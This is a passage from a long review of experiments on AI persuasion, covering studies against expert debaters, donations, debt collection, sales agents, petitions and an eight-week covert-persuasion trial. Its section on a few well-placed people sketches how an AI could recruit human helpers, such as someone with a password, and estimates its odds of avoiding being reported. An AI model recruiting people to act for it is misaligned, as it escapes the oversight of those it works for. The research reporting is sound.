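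Five medical experts reviewed 120 of the consultations and broadly agreed with the automatic scores, but their review checked only the scoring. The patients were still simulated, and Bean and colleagues' results are a reason not to use the scores to predict how the models would do with real people. Some of the failures probably don't depend on whether the patient is simulated. Failing to ask about past illnesses is an omission with any patient, although a real one might mention them anyway. The results on how well a model copes with vague answers depend much more on whether the simulated patient is vague in the way that people are.

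*InterviewPlayground* (2026) compares 450 people with a set of simulated participants in research interviews, in which five AI interviewers question both groups about the same three topics.

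## How AI out-persuades experts in text conversation

In MindGames, o3 persuaded people at least as well as human volunteers did, although it asked its targets hardly any questions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against tougher opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited champion debaters and professional fundraisers, and offered the best of these experts up to £1,000. The models were more persuasive than every group of people they faced.

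### The contest with human experts

The study consists of four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets. In the first three, each target rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat and then rated it again. Software randomly assigned each target to a human persuader or a language model, and targets weren't told which. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were instructed to rely on information. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, with six messages from the target and six replies.

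A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive effect is how far the other targets' final ratings exceeded this group's, adjusted for the issue and for each target's first rating.

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited four groups of people to compete against the models, three of them chosen as skilled persuaders. The first group was 132 laypeople from the recruitment platform Prolific. For the second, they ran a three-week tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth. The third was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which ten positions everyone would argue for. The fourth was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

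| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Top prize | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | £10 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | £1,000 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | £1,000 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | £1,000 | Issues announced a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

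For each conversation, the tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by the ratio of their persuasive effect to the AI's. Matching the AI would have earned them £15 per conversation, but the debaters averaged about £8.50.

An average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so the researchers also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a debater, while the models averaged 13.9. The method pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average, which is sensible when someone has held only 20 or so conversations but could also hide an exceptional persuader. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. Chance alone would have produced about 16 such estimates if every persuader had been as good as the AI.

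The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and its lead was larger among targets who initially opposed the position. Of these, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

### Real donations

Moving a slider takes the target almost no effort, and it may not predict what the target will do. In an earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), several of the same researchers found that conversations with AI made people more than 10 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but the versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Information about the issue gave models an advantage in changing attitudes but not in getting people to act.

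The fourth experiment therefore measured donations. Each target received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after the chat. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against them and was told to explain what an individual donation achieves instead of giving general facts about the cause.

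The AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence per person over the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who donated also gave more. Targets rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them, from stirring their emotions to helping them plan the donation. It is hard to learn much about technique from uniformly high ratings, because people who feel convinced may rate everything higher.

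The canvassers presumably did most of their earlier fundraising face to face, so a text chat kept them from using some of their skills. People also give away a pound they have just received more easily than money they have earned. Still, the result shows that the AI's advantage isn't confined to changing opinions.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the models

In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap from both sides. First, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They also got feedback of an exactness that most human persuaders never get, because they could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the target's opinion and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

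After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims per conversation. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Measured against the models in the same experiment, they had been 6.0 points behind before coaching and were 4.1 behind afterwards. (The 4.6 in the table compares them with the models' average over three experiments.)

The other approach was to hold the models back. In the first experiment, debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. In the second, some of the models had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to about the debaters' length. Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the requested length every day with the formula

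ℓₜ = (E − pₜ · Mₜ) / (1 − pₜ)

Here E is the target average length, pₜ is the share of conversations collected by day t, and Mₜ is the model's average length so far. If half the conversations were done and a model had averaged 60 words against a target of 51, the next request would be for (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words.

The slowed models averaged 55 words per reply, and their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Targets talked to the slowed models for about as many turns as to the unrestricted ones, so shorter conversations were not the reason.

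This is the study's most informative result about what kind of skill the models have. When limited to human speed and length, they were as good as some of the best debaters in the world after a day of coaching, but they showed no sign of better judgement about what to say to the person they were talking to. Their advantage depended entirely on being able to write more, and faster.

### Whether the number of claims is the cause

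Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to the number of fact-checkable claims the models made, which was about 37 per conversation for the unrestricted models and about 12 for the slowed ones. Slowing the models also lowered targets' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell about half as much, and the slowed models seemed more human.

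The researchers then compared 13 conditions from the first two experiments, including the laypeople, the tournament winners, the debaters, and different models with and without the restriction. Claim density predicted persuasive effect with an R² of 0.89, so a straight line accounted for 89% of the variation between the conditions' averages. They measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so the line predicts the same increase in persuasion from 5 to 10 claims as from 20 to 40. After they accounted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a person or a model made no significant difference.

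Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and counting only accurate claims gave a weaker prediction (0.75) than counting all claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether targets thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

An earlier, larger study suggests the same. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, randomly varying the models' instructions. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions based on psychological techniques were less effective than asking for facts. Moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep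 canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences, were also less effective than the plain instruction to persuade. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

That study also found that 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product rather than the source of the persuasive effect, because telling a Llama model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive.

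These results are good evidence that information matters, but weaker evidence that the number of claims does. Restricting a model changes its speed, the length of its messages and its claims all at once. The R² also comes from only 13 averages, and the conditions differ in many other ways. The number of claims also poorly explains the coached debaters' results. Coaching increased their claims by 54%, or about 1.6 claims, which implies that they made fewer than five per conversation afterwards. The slowed models made about 12 and were no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or something besides claims helped them.

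Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) test this more directly in *Just the Facts*, which studies conversations where an AI argues against a conspiracy theory that the participant believes. In their first experiment, with 1,290 Americans and GPT-4, belief fell by 10.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When they forbade the model to use evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. In another version, they asked for replies as short as possible. This halved the length and cut the number of claims per conversation from 26 to 18, but belief fell by 13.8 points.

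At 0.3 points per claim, losing eight or nine claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.5 points. Costello and colleagues instead estimated a gain of 2.7, with a plausible range from a loss of 1.5 to a gain of 6.9. The comparison is imperfect, because conspiracy theories are not policy issues and someone who has already heard 18 objections may not need another eight. Still, the result suggests that a persuader with relevant evidence can leave out many claims.

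Facts may not be necessary for the smaller effects that models have on some political questions. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 tried to change Americans' minds about immigration or about teachers' political views in the classroom. One version used a counselling method called motivational interviewing, asking people about their own reasons and supplying no new arguments. It was about as persuasive as the versions that argued, though none moved people by much more than 4 points.

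Hackenburg and colleagues leave open how making more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. More claims might also make up for not knowing the target. If the roofer would respond to one argument out of 30, a persuader who makes all 30 will include it without having to know which one it is.

### What knowledge of the particular person adds

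Many people expect AI to persuade by tailoring its arguments to each individual. The clearest apparent support for this came from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people held short written debates against either GPT-4 or another participant, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

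When GPT-4 had these six facts, the odds that someone would agree more with their opponent's side were 81% higher than when the opponent was a human without the facts. Without them, GPT-4's advantage was 22%, which could be due to chance. Human opponents who had the facts did no better than those who didn't.

Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the personal facts than without them. In September 2026 they withdrew this claim after finding a calculation error (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). In the corrected comparison, the odds of persuasion are still 49% higher with the personal facts, but the confidence interval runs from 3% lower to 128% higher, so the facts may have helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all. The finding that GPT-4 with personal facts was more persuasive than people still stands, though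 some of that advantage may be due to GPT-4 alone.

The 2025 *Science* study is large enough to give a more precise answer. Hackenburg and colleagues personalised the conversations in three ways. In the simplest, they included the target's first rating and written explanation of it in the prompt. In the other two, they also used personal data to train either the models themselves or a second model that chose between possible replies. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the study's preprint, lists age, education, party, political knowledge and trust in AI among these data.

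Averaged over all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no single method added more than 1 point. The study found larger gains from other changes:

| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
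| Choosing each reply with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with that of March 2025 | 3.50 |

The study used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. It had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the target's mind, and the system sent the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidates. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the researchers attribute the difference between them to post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from text.

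Tailoring can help only to the extent that different people respond to different arguments. If the best argument for a policy is the same for nearly everyone, knowing a person's age and party helps little. Hackenburg and colleagues take the small gain from tailoring as support for theories that assume people differ only slightly in which arguments persuade them.

In earlier experiments with written messages, reported in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that messages GPT-4 tailored to personal attributes were no more persuasive than its general ones. Argyle and colleagues found the same in experiments large enough to detect a difference of 2 points. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that donation appeals aimed at the wrong kind of person did worse than untargeted ones.

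However, these experiments measure the value of information the model receives in advance. A model also learns about the target from the conversation, and a model without personal data can use what the target writes just as well. The reward model also used what the target wrote, since it scored each candidate reply using the whole conversation so far. Some of the reward model's gain in the table could therefore come from adapting to the individual.

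The advantage of conversation over a fixed message gives a rough upper limit on how much adapting to the target adds. In the *Science* study, talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Adaptation accounts for only part of this difference, because a conversation also contains more information than a 200-word message. When Costello and colleagues replaced the dialogue about conspiracy theories with a single message, the message kept about 79% of the effect. But the model wrote that message after reading the participant's reasons for the belief, and no version of the experiment withheld those reasons. The experiment therefore shows that a model can persuade without back-and-forth, but doesn't show whether it can do so without knowing why someone believes something.

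Personal information probably matters more when it determines which facts are relevant. In MindGames, o3 persuaded far more people who held their own values when it could see their survey answers, although that result depended on which games the researchers excluded. A message about prompt payment may suit any tradesman, in which case knowing more about the roofer adds nothing. But if he is staying away because he quarrelled with the last tenant, more claims about the leak won't help. Researchers have mostly tested the kind of personal data that an advertiser has, which is very different from what a colleague or relative knows.

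### People argue back less

A persuader may also do well because of how the target behaves. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model always argued against people's views on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

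Tomaino's explanation is that people see no point in trying to change an AI's mind. In pilot studies, many thought an AI's position was fixed in advance, or that it couldn't really hold an opinion. When people don't bother to defend their own view, they are more open to the opposing one.

This could account for part of the AI's lead over the debaters. Nobody told those targets whether their partner was a person, but 294 words arriving in under a second strongly suggest an AI. Slowing the models made them seem more human, so it may have made them less persuasive partly by encouraging targets to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related possibility, that long, rapid messages leave people less opportunity to think of objections.

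Other experiments have found no effect of the partner's supposed identity. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert, and the conversations worked equally well in both groups. Perhaps people don't expect to change an expert's mind either, but think another participant is worth arguing with. Gallegos and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found no significant difference in persuasiveness between messages labeled as AI and those labeled as human. This doesn't contradict Tomaino, because people can't argue with a fixed message, whatever its label.

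Telling people what a chatbot has been instructed to do reduces its persuasive effect more than telling them it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra argue for a policy in conversations with 1,500 British adults, using the fact-based instruction from the *Science* study. Support rose by 12.6 points without any notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Almost everyone had recognised the chatbot as an AI anyway. A third group also read the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide its purpose, and their support rose by only 6.3 points. They reported arguing against the chatbot more, and found it colder and more manipulative.

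Telling people that an AI intends to persuade them may not be enough to have this effect. Costello and colleagues told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and their belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than usual. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had also learned that the chatbot had been instructed to conceal what it was doing, which may be what put them on their guard.

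### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their targets again. In the three experiments on attitudes, 2,782 people repeated their ratings five to ten months after the conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but the AI's lead remained when they checked for differences in who answered.

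In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so most of the change had gone by then, though not at once. The AI's effect didn't fade faster than the human persuaders' did, although it should have if people had accepted its claims only because they had no time to question them.

The targets in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the first. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they gave. This hardly matters for a single donation, since the charity already has the money. Likewise, the roofer only has to stay persuaded from Monday to Thursday. But an aim that depends on someone's continued support, such as a change in company policy, needs an effect that lasts or a persuader who comes back.

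### Conditions that favour the models

The people being persuaded were paid volunteers, many of whom took part several times. They spent a quarter of an hour reading and answering long messages, which few people would do for an unknown campaign. The AI's lead over experts held in people's first sessions and in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, but none of those subgroups consisted of people who would have refused to talk.

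Persuaders and targets were also strangers, so the study can't show whether an AI would out-persuade a friend or a family doctor, who starts with trust that a debater in an anonymous chat doesn't have. Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they recruited.

Text conversation favors fast writers, and the chat software increased the AI's advantage by preventing human persuaders from pasting in prepared passages or typing while they waited for a reply. These rules kept AI-generated text out of the human conversations, but a real campaign worker would have prepared answers to use. In speech, nobody can deliver 294 words in under a second, so much of the speed advantage would disappear. Tone of voice and the speaker's standing might matter more in speech, although the researchers cite experiments in which video added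 little to political messages.

The roofer differs from these targets in most of these respects. He already knows the landlord, nobody pays him to read long messages, and he may prefer to talk on the phone.

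## Influence outside a single, willing conversation

The people in those experiments had agreed to talk and had little to lose by giving way. Even the donors in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment were giving away only part of a pound they had just received. The roofer would have to turn down a better-paying customer, and he never agreed to let anyone try to change his mind. AI has mostly done less well under conditions like his.

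### Collecting debts by phone

Debt collectors ask people to do something they would much rather not do. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied an online lender in China that used both people and AI to phone borrowers who had missed a payment. The study had records of more than 22 million overdue debts, starting in April 2021.

Unlike today's models, the AI callers spoke in an obviously synthetic voice, sorted each reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script. They usually asked the borrower to pay within two hours, but allowed until the end of the day if the borrower wanted longer. They warned of late fees and a damaged credit record, and might suggest borrowing from family. If the borrower started yelling, the AI ended the call because the reply fitted no category.

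Choi and colleagues first used the lender's rule for assigning callers. The lender left nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with AI callers permanently and moved larger debts to human callers by the sixth day. Someone who owes 299 yuan is much like someone who owes 301, so if repayment jumps at the threshold, the type of caller is the most likely reason. After about a month, AI callers had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount than human callers, and after a year they were still 5 points behind.

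The long-run gap was only about 2 points among borrowers with high credit scores and widest among those with low scores. Choi and colleagues suggest that people who can easily pay mostly need a reminder, which a simple machine can give, while others need persuading.

The second comparison was a true experiment. Each month the lender took a random 10% of the larger debts, and Choi and colleagues looked at borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time. Half heard from AI callers for four days and then from people, and the other half heard only from people. After four days, the AI had collected 12 points less. Once people took over, the gap narrowed to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but it was still 0.7 points a year later. Borrowers who had started with the AI were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments.

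The lasting harm was small, but oddly, almost a year of human calls didn't undo it. To test whether any poor start would have the same effect, Choi and colleagues looked at borrowers whose first call came on a weekend or from an inexperienced person. These borrowers also paid less at first, by 1.5 and 1.1 points respectively, but they caught up within days. Those calls were only slightly less effective than usual, so the comparison can't show what would happen after four days of calls from a person who was as bad at the job as the AI.

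### Promises to a machine

To find out why the AI did worse, Choi and colleagues compared the first call each borrower in the experiment answered. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds, but its conversations were 31 seconds shorter on average. The share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and the share who paid that day was 18 points lower.

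Part of the difference in promises comes from how the lender counted them. The AI recorded a promise only if the borrower agreed to pay the same day, while human callers also counted promises to pay by the end of the next day. But this can't explain why borrowers who had promised a person were 20 percentage points more likely to pay by the end of the day than borrowers who had promised the AI, even though some promises made to people weren't due until the next day.

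Among borrowers who spoke to a person, those who promised to pay were 25 points more likely to pay that day than those who didn't. Among those who spoke to the AI, the gap was only 13 points. The AI also mislabelled some calls. A research assistant reviewed 100 calls in which the AI had recorded a promise and found that 16 contained none. Of 100 calls in which the AI had recorded no promise, 5 contained one. If the mislabelled borrowers paid at the same rates as the rest, correct labels would raise the gap to about 16 points, still well below 25. Borrowers also decide for themselves whether to promise, so these figures can't prove that the promise caused the payment.

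Human callers had other advantages. They phoned more often, and their pay depended on what they collected. Choi and colleagues estimate that the AI's longer pauses between calls account for about 1.7 points of its 8.8-point shortfall on the first day. Human callers were also quicker to phone a borrower's parents or colleagues. From April 2022 the lender stopped all such calls in the first days, but the AI still collected 9.4 points less by day four.

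Choi and colleagues suggest that people may not feel they owe a machine anything, or may find it less unpleasant to let one down. This suggestion is the part of the study most likely to still apply. The 9-point gap doesn't show how much AI could collect today, since a current model would cope far better with a borrower who yells. A single upgrade in 2021 raised the amount collected in the first days by 3 points. But better conversation wouldn't necessarily make borrowers feel obliged to keep their promises to a machine. The study can't fully separate the two problems, because its AI conversed poorly and was also obviously a machine.

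The second problem is the worrying one for the landlord. His model can explain that people keep promises because they feel guilty about breaking them, but the roofer may not feel guilty about breaking one he made to the model. The landlord could avoid this by making the last call himself.

### Newer sales agents

Newer evidence on unwelcome phone calls is scarce. A team at the University of Cologne registered a field experiment with fully automated customer service calls, *Justification for AI Use* (2025), but the registry lists it as still in development. Jabarian and Henkel tested a voice agent that did better than human recruiters, but its calls were with job applicants, who want them.

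Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues (2025), in *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales*, built a sales agent on a Gemini model from 2025. They studied recordings of a company's best callers and wrote the agent's instructions from them. The agent and human callers then phoned people acting as customers, who followed the same scripts for both. One customer was cooperative, one sceptical about the price, and one frustrated or uninterested. Seven experienced evaluators scored recordings of these calls without knowing which caller was the AI.

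The agent was about as good as people at introducing itself and explaining the product, but worse at pressing for a sale and answering objections. It did worse on objections even though its instructions included tactics for common ones, such as stressing long-term value when a customer complains about the price.

Some of the trouble was easy to fix. The instructions hadn't made clear that the aim was to book an appointment, and they stressed politeness so much that the agent kept letting customers take over the call. The researchers rewrote them and gave the model some extra training, including a dozen examples of well-handled objections. Its scores for handling objections and driving the sale rose by roughly 20%, though it remained slightly behind people with the most difficult customer. These scores rate how a call sounded, not influence, because a customer who is following a script can't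 be talked into anything.

The best recent evidence on real purchases comes from text chat. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo, a sales agent made by Tannenbaum's own company, on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors. Revenue per visitor was 10% higher on average with Javo than with no agent. Twenty of the sites also had human staff answering chats. On those sites, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with Javo went on to buy, book or take a similar step, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with staff. A conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with staff.

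The trial assigned visitors at random, but they chose whether to write. Javo greeted them after 25 seconds, while the staff used each site's normal chat window, so the people who wrote to Javo may have differed from those who wrote to staff. Even so, Javo only tied with ordinary sales staff, a much weaker result than the models' lead over champion debaters. Shoppers may already know roughly what they want, and information can't change practical limits such as whether a sofa fits in the living room.

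Javo also shows the value of feedback. Its developers trained it on 4.6 million commercial conversations and taught it to prefer replies that had been followed by progress towards a sale. Ordinary training text mostly lacks this record of who said what and whether it worked. Among visitors who used the chat, Javo's sales rate was 21.6% higher than that of GPT-5.2, a much more general frontier model with the same tools and instructions. GPT-5.2 is no longer current, and the company had an obvious interest in the outcome.

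Javo's chat window told visitors that they were dealing with an AI, which apparently did little harm. In a 2019 field experiment that Tannenbaum describes, bots offering loan renewals did as well as proficient workers when customers weren't told they were bots, but disclosing it at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7%. People may have grown used to AI since then, or they may mind it less when they choose to visit a shop than when a machine calls them.

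### Changing a mind and getting someone to act

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions, but the lender needed its borrowers to act, since they presumably already knew they owed the money. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tests whether the results extend to actions, using real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. After chatting with a model, British adults could sign by entering their name and email address on a separate website. Across two experiments with 14,779 participants in total, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second.

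In the first experiment, the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it had a correlation of only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, the correlation was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies.

These correlations compare versions of the persuader, so they don't rule out that individuals who came to support the petition were more likely to sign it. They are also very imprecise. With 15 data points, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

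The individual strategies are more informative. Supplying facts about the issue worked best for changing opinions and worst for getting signatures:

| Strategy | Increase in signing (points) |
|---|---|
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |
| Leading people from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Helping people plan when and how they would act | 21.2 |
| Free choice among all the strategies | 23.7 |

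Even the worst strategy worked, and the gaps between them are modest.

The two effects also came from mostly different people. Opinions changed mostly among participants who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who had. Supporters who haven't signed may only need to be asked, as may borrowers who have the money to repay.

Signing a petition takes a minute, and the researchers warn that their results may not extend to more demanding behaviour. Their first experiment offers slight evidence of this limit. Participants could raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at three pence a click. Talking to the AI added an average of 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

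### Eight weeks of covert argument

People who use a chatbot every day give it far more time than they would give a campaigner. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could use that time to covertly change its users' minds. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

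Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a two-option question about the policy.

Covert persuasion may be weak. A remark slipped into an answer about something else contains fewer claims than a conversation devoted to the policy, and the user has no particular reason to reconsider. Some of its effect may also have worn off before the end. In the 2025 *Science* study, GPT-4o's effect fell by more than half within a month, so an argument from the second week might have had little effect by the eighth.

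The other possibility is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to argue, because few people discuss economic policy with one. Suppose covert argument works just as well as an open conversation, but only 9.4% of users bring up the policy. The average shift would then be 0.094 × 0.36 ≈ 0.034, which is what the experiment found. An average this small can mean that everyone moved slightly or that about one person in ten moved much more.

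The conversation logs could help to decide between the two explanations. The covert and ordinary chatbots should behave alike until someone mentions the policy, so the users who mention it should be similar in both groups. If those users ended up with very different views depending on which chatbot they had, the covert chatbot was persuasive but had too few chances to argue. If their views hardly differed, its arguments were weak even when it had the chance to make them.

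Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. For politics, this holds on either reading, at least while chatbots wait for the user to raise the subject. A chatbot that kept bringing up tax policy would have more opportunities to persuade but would also be easier to notice. Which reading is right matters more in other settings. A shopping assistant has an opportunity to influence the customer in every conversation, and so does a model that helps an engineer with technical decisions all day. If the effect was small because the chatbot had few opportunities, the experiment offers little reassurance about either of these settings.

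### Reach and attention

The social scientist Felix Simon argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that being persuasive is easier than first getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. Experiments skip the problem of getting attention because researchers pay for it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates receiving a message from accepting it.

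In two examples from American campaigns in 2026, fewer than 2% of chatbot texts led to a conversation. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a congressional candidate in West Virginia used a chatbot to send voters 23,000 messages, and about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with it. Separately, a firm sent more than 3 million texts, which led to about 35,000 conversations, or 1.2%.

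The average effect on everyone a campaign contacts is

average effect = share who talk × effect per conversation

CBS News also describes an experiment before the 2024 presidential election in which chatbots moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. At a reply rate of 1.7%, an effect of 4 points per conversation averages 0.017 × 4 ≈ 0.07 points per person contacted. An effect of 13 points, about what the models achieved in their contest with the debaters, would average 0.22. Even tripling the effect of each conversation would therefore barely change the average view of the people contacted. The calculation assumes that people who answer a campaign's text are as persuadable as paid volunteers, but they may be more or less so.

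Cheap messages can partly make up for a low reply rate. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with ordinary campaign methods, including the cost of reaching people. The saving is modest, given that language models make the conversation itself almost free.

Large-scale influence has also been hard to find outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli points out that every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, and argues that the models' success in studies has not led to persuasion in the real world. After the US midterm elections in November 2026, CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reported that foreign influence campaigns had struggled to find an audience. On X, three groups of accounts linked to China got most of their attention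 from within their own circles. The Democrats won easily even though campaigns and their allies had spent more than $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, mostly for Republicans.

These failures are better evidence about reach than about conversation, because an advertisement or a post can't answer objections. An election result also can't show how the same campaign would have gone without the AI material. Covert operations may go undetected, and one expert CNA interviewed noted that people who have been targeted have a reason to keep quiet about it.

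### A few well-placed people

Low reply rates matter much less to a persuader who needs only a few people. Tadepalli mentions a scenario where an AI that can't yet act in the world on its own convinces humans to act for it. One person with the right password might be enough. The AI may not even have to compete for that person's attention if the two already work together.

The few people who respond can also spend a long time talking to a machine. A partner at the firm that sent 3 million texts told CBS News that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. He described a woman who, after more than half an hour, told the chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism. She said she had never told anyone before, and that the chatbot had asked the right questions. He sells the service, but even if the true figures were much lower, people would still be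 giving the chatbot a lot of time.

Suppose an AI approaches *n* people and each agrees with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one agrees is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 2% and 50 people, this comes to 64%. A persuader that would be useless in an election could therefore have a good chance of finding one helper. But people who refuse can report the attempt. If one refusal in ten leads to a report that ends the attempt, the chance of finding a helper first falls to about 17%. The AI would also do worse than the formula implies if everyone had the same good reason to refuse.

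These numbers are invented, and the experiments don't supply real ones. A shift of 13 points on an opinion scale doesn't mean that 13% of people would break a rule at work if a machine asked them to. The debt study suggests that people resist a burdensome request more when it comes from an obvious machine than from a person, and are less likely to follow through if they agree, so the roofer might say yes to a machine and still not turn up.

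In the petition study, by contrast, the models got most of their extra signatures from people who already agreed, so an AI in search of a few helpers might do best to look for sympathisers rather than try to convert anyone. To find them, it would need to draw out people's views more than argue with them. Some of the sympathisers would also have to be in the right positions, and people sympathetic enough to sign a petition may not be willing to risk their jobs.

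## Acting inside companies, markets and negotiations

Who a model needs to convince depends on how the organisation works. Suppose the roofer never comes, rain ruins the ceiling below, and the landlord's model has to get an insurance company to pay for the damage. A claims handler reads the form, a surveyor may inspect the ceiling, and a manager signs off on large payments. Convincing one of them may achieve nothing if another has the final say.

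### Written rules and unwritten facts

Some of what the model needs to know is written down. The insurance policy lists the damage it covers and sets a deadline for claims, and the law limits when the insurer can refuse to pay. Models learn this kind of information well from text, as their law exam results suggest.

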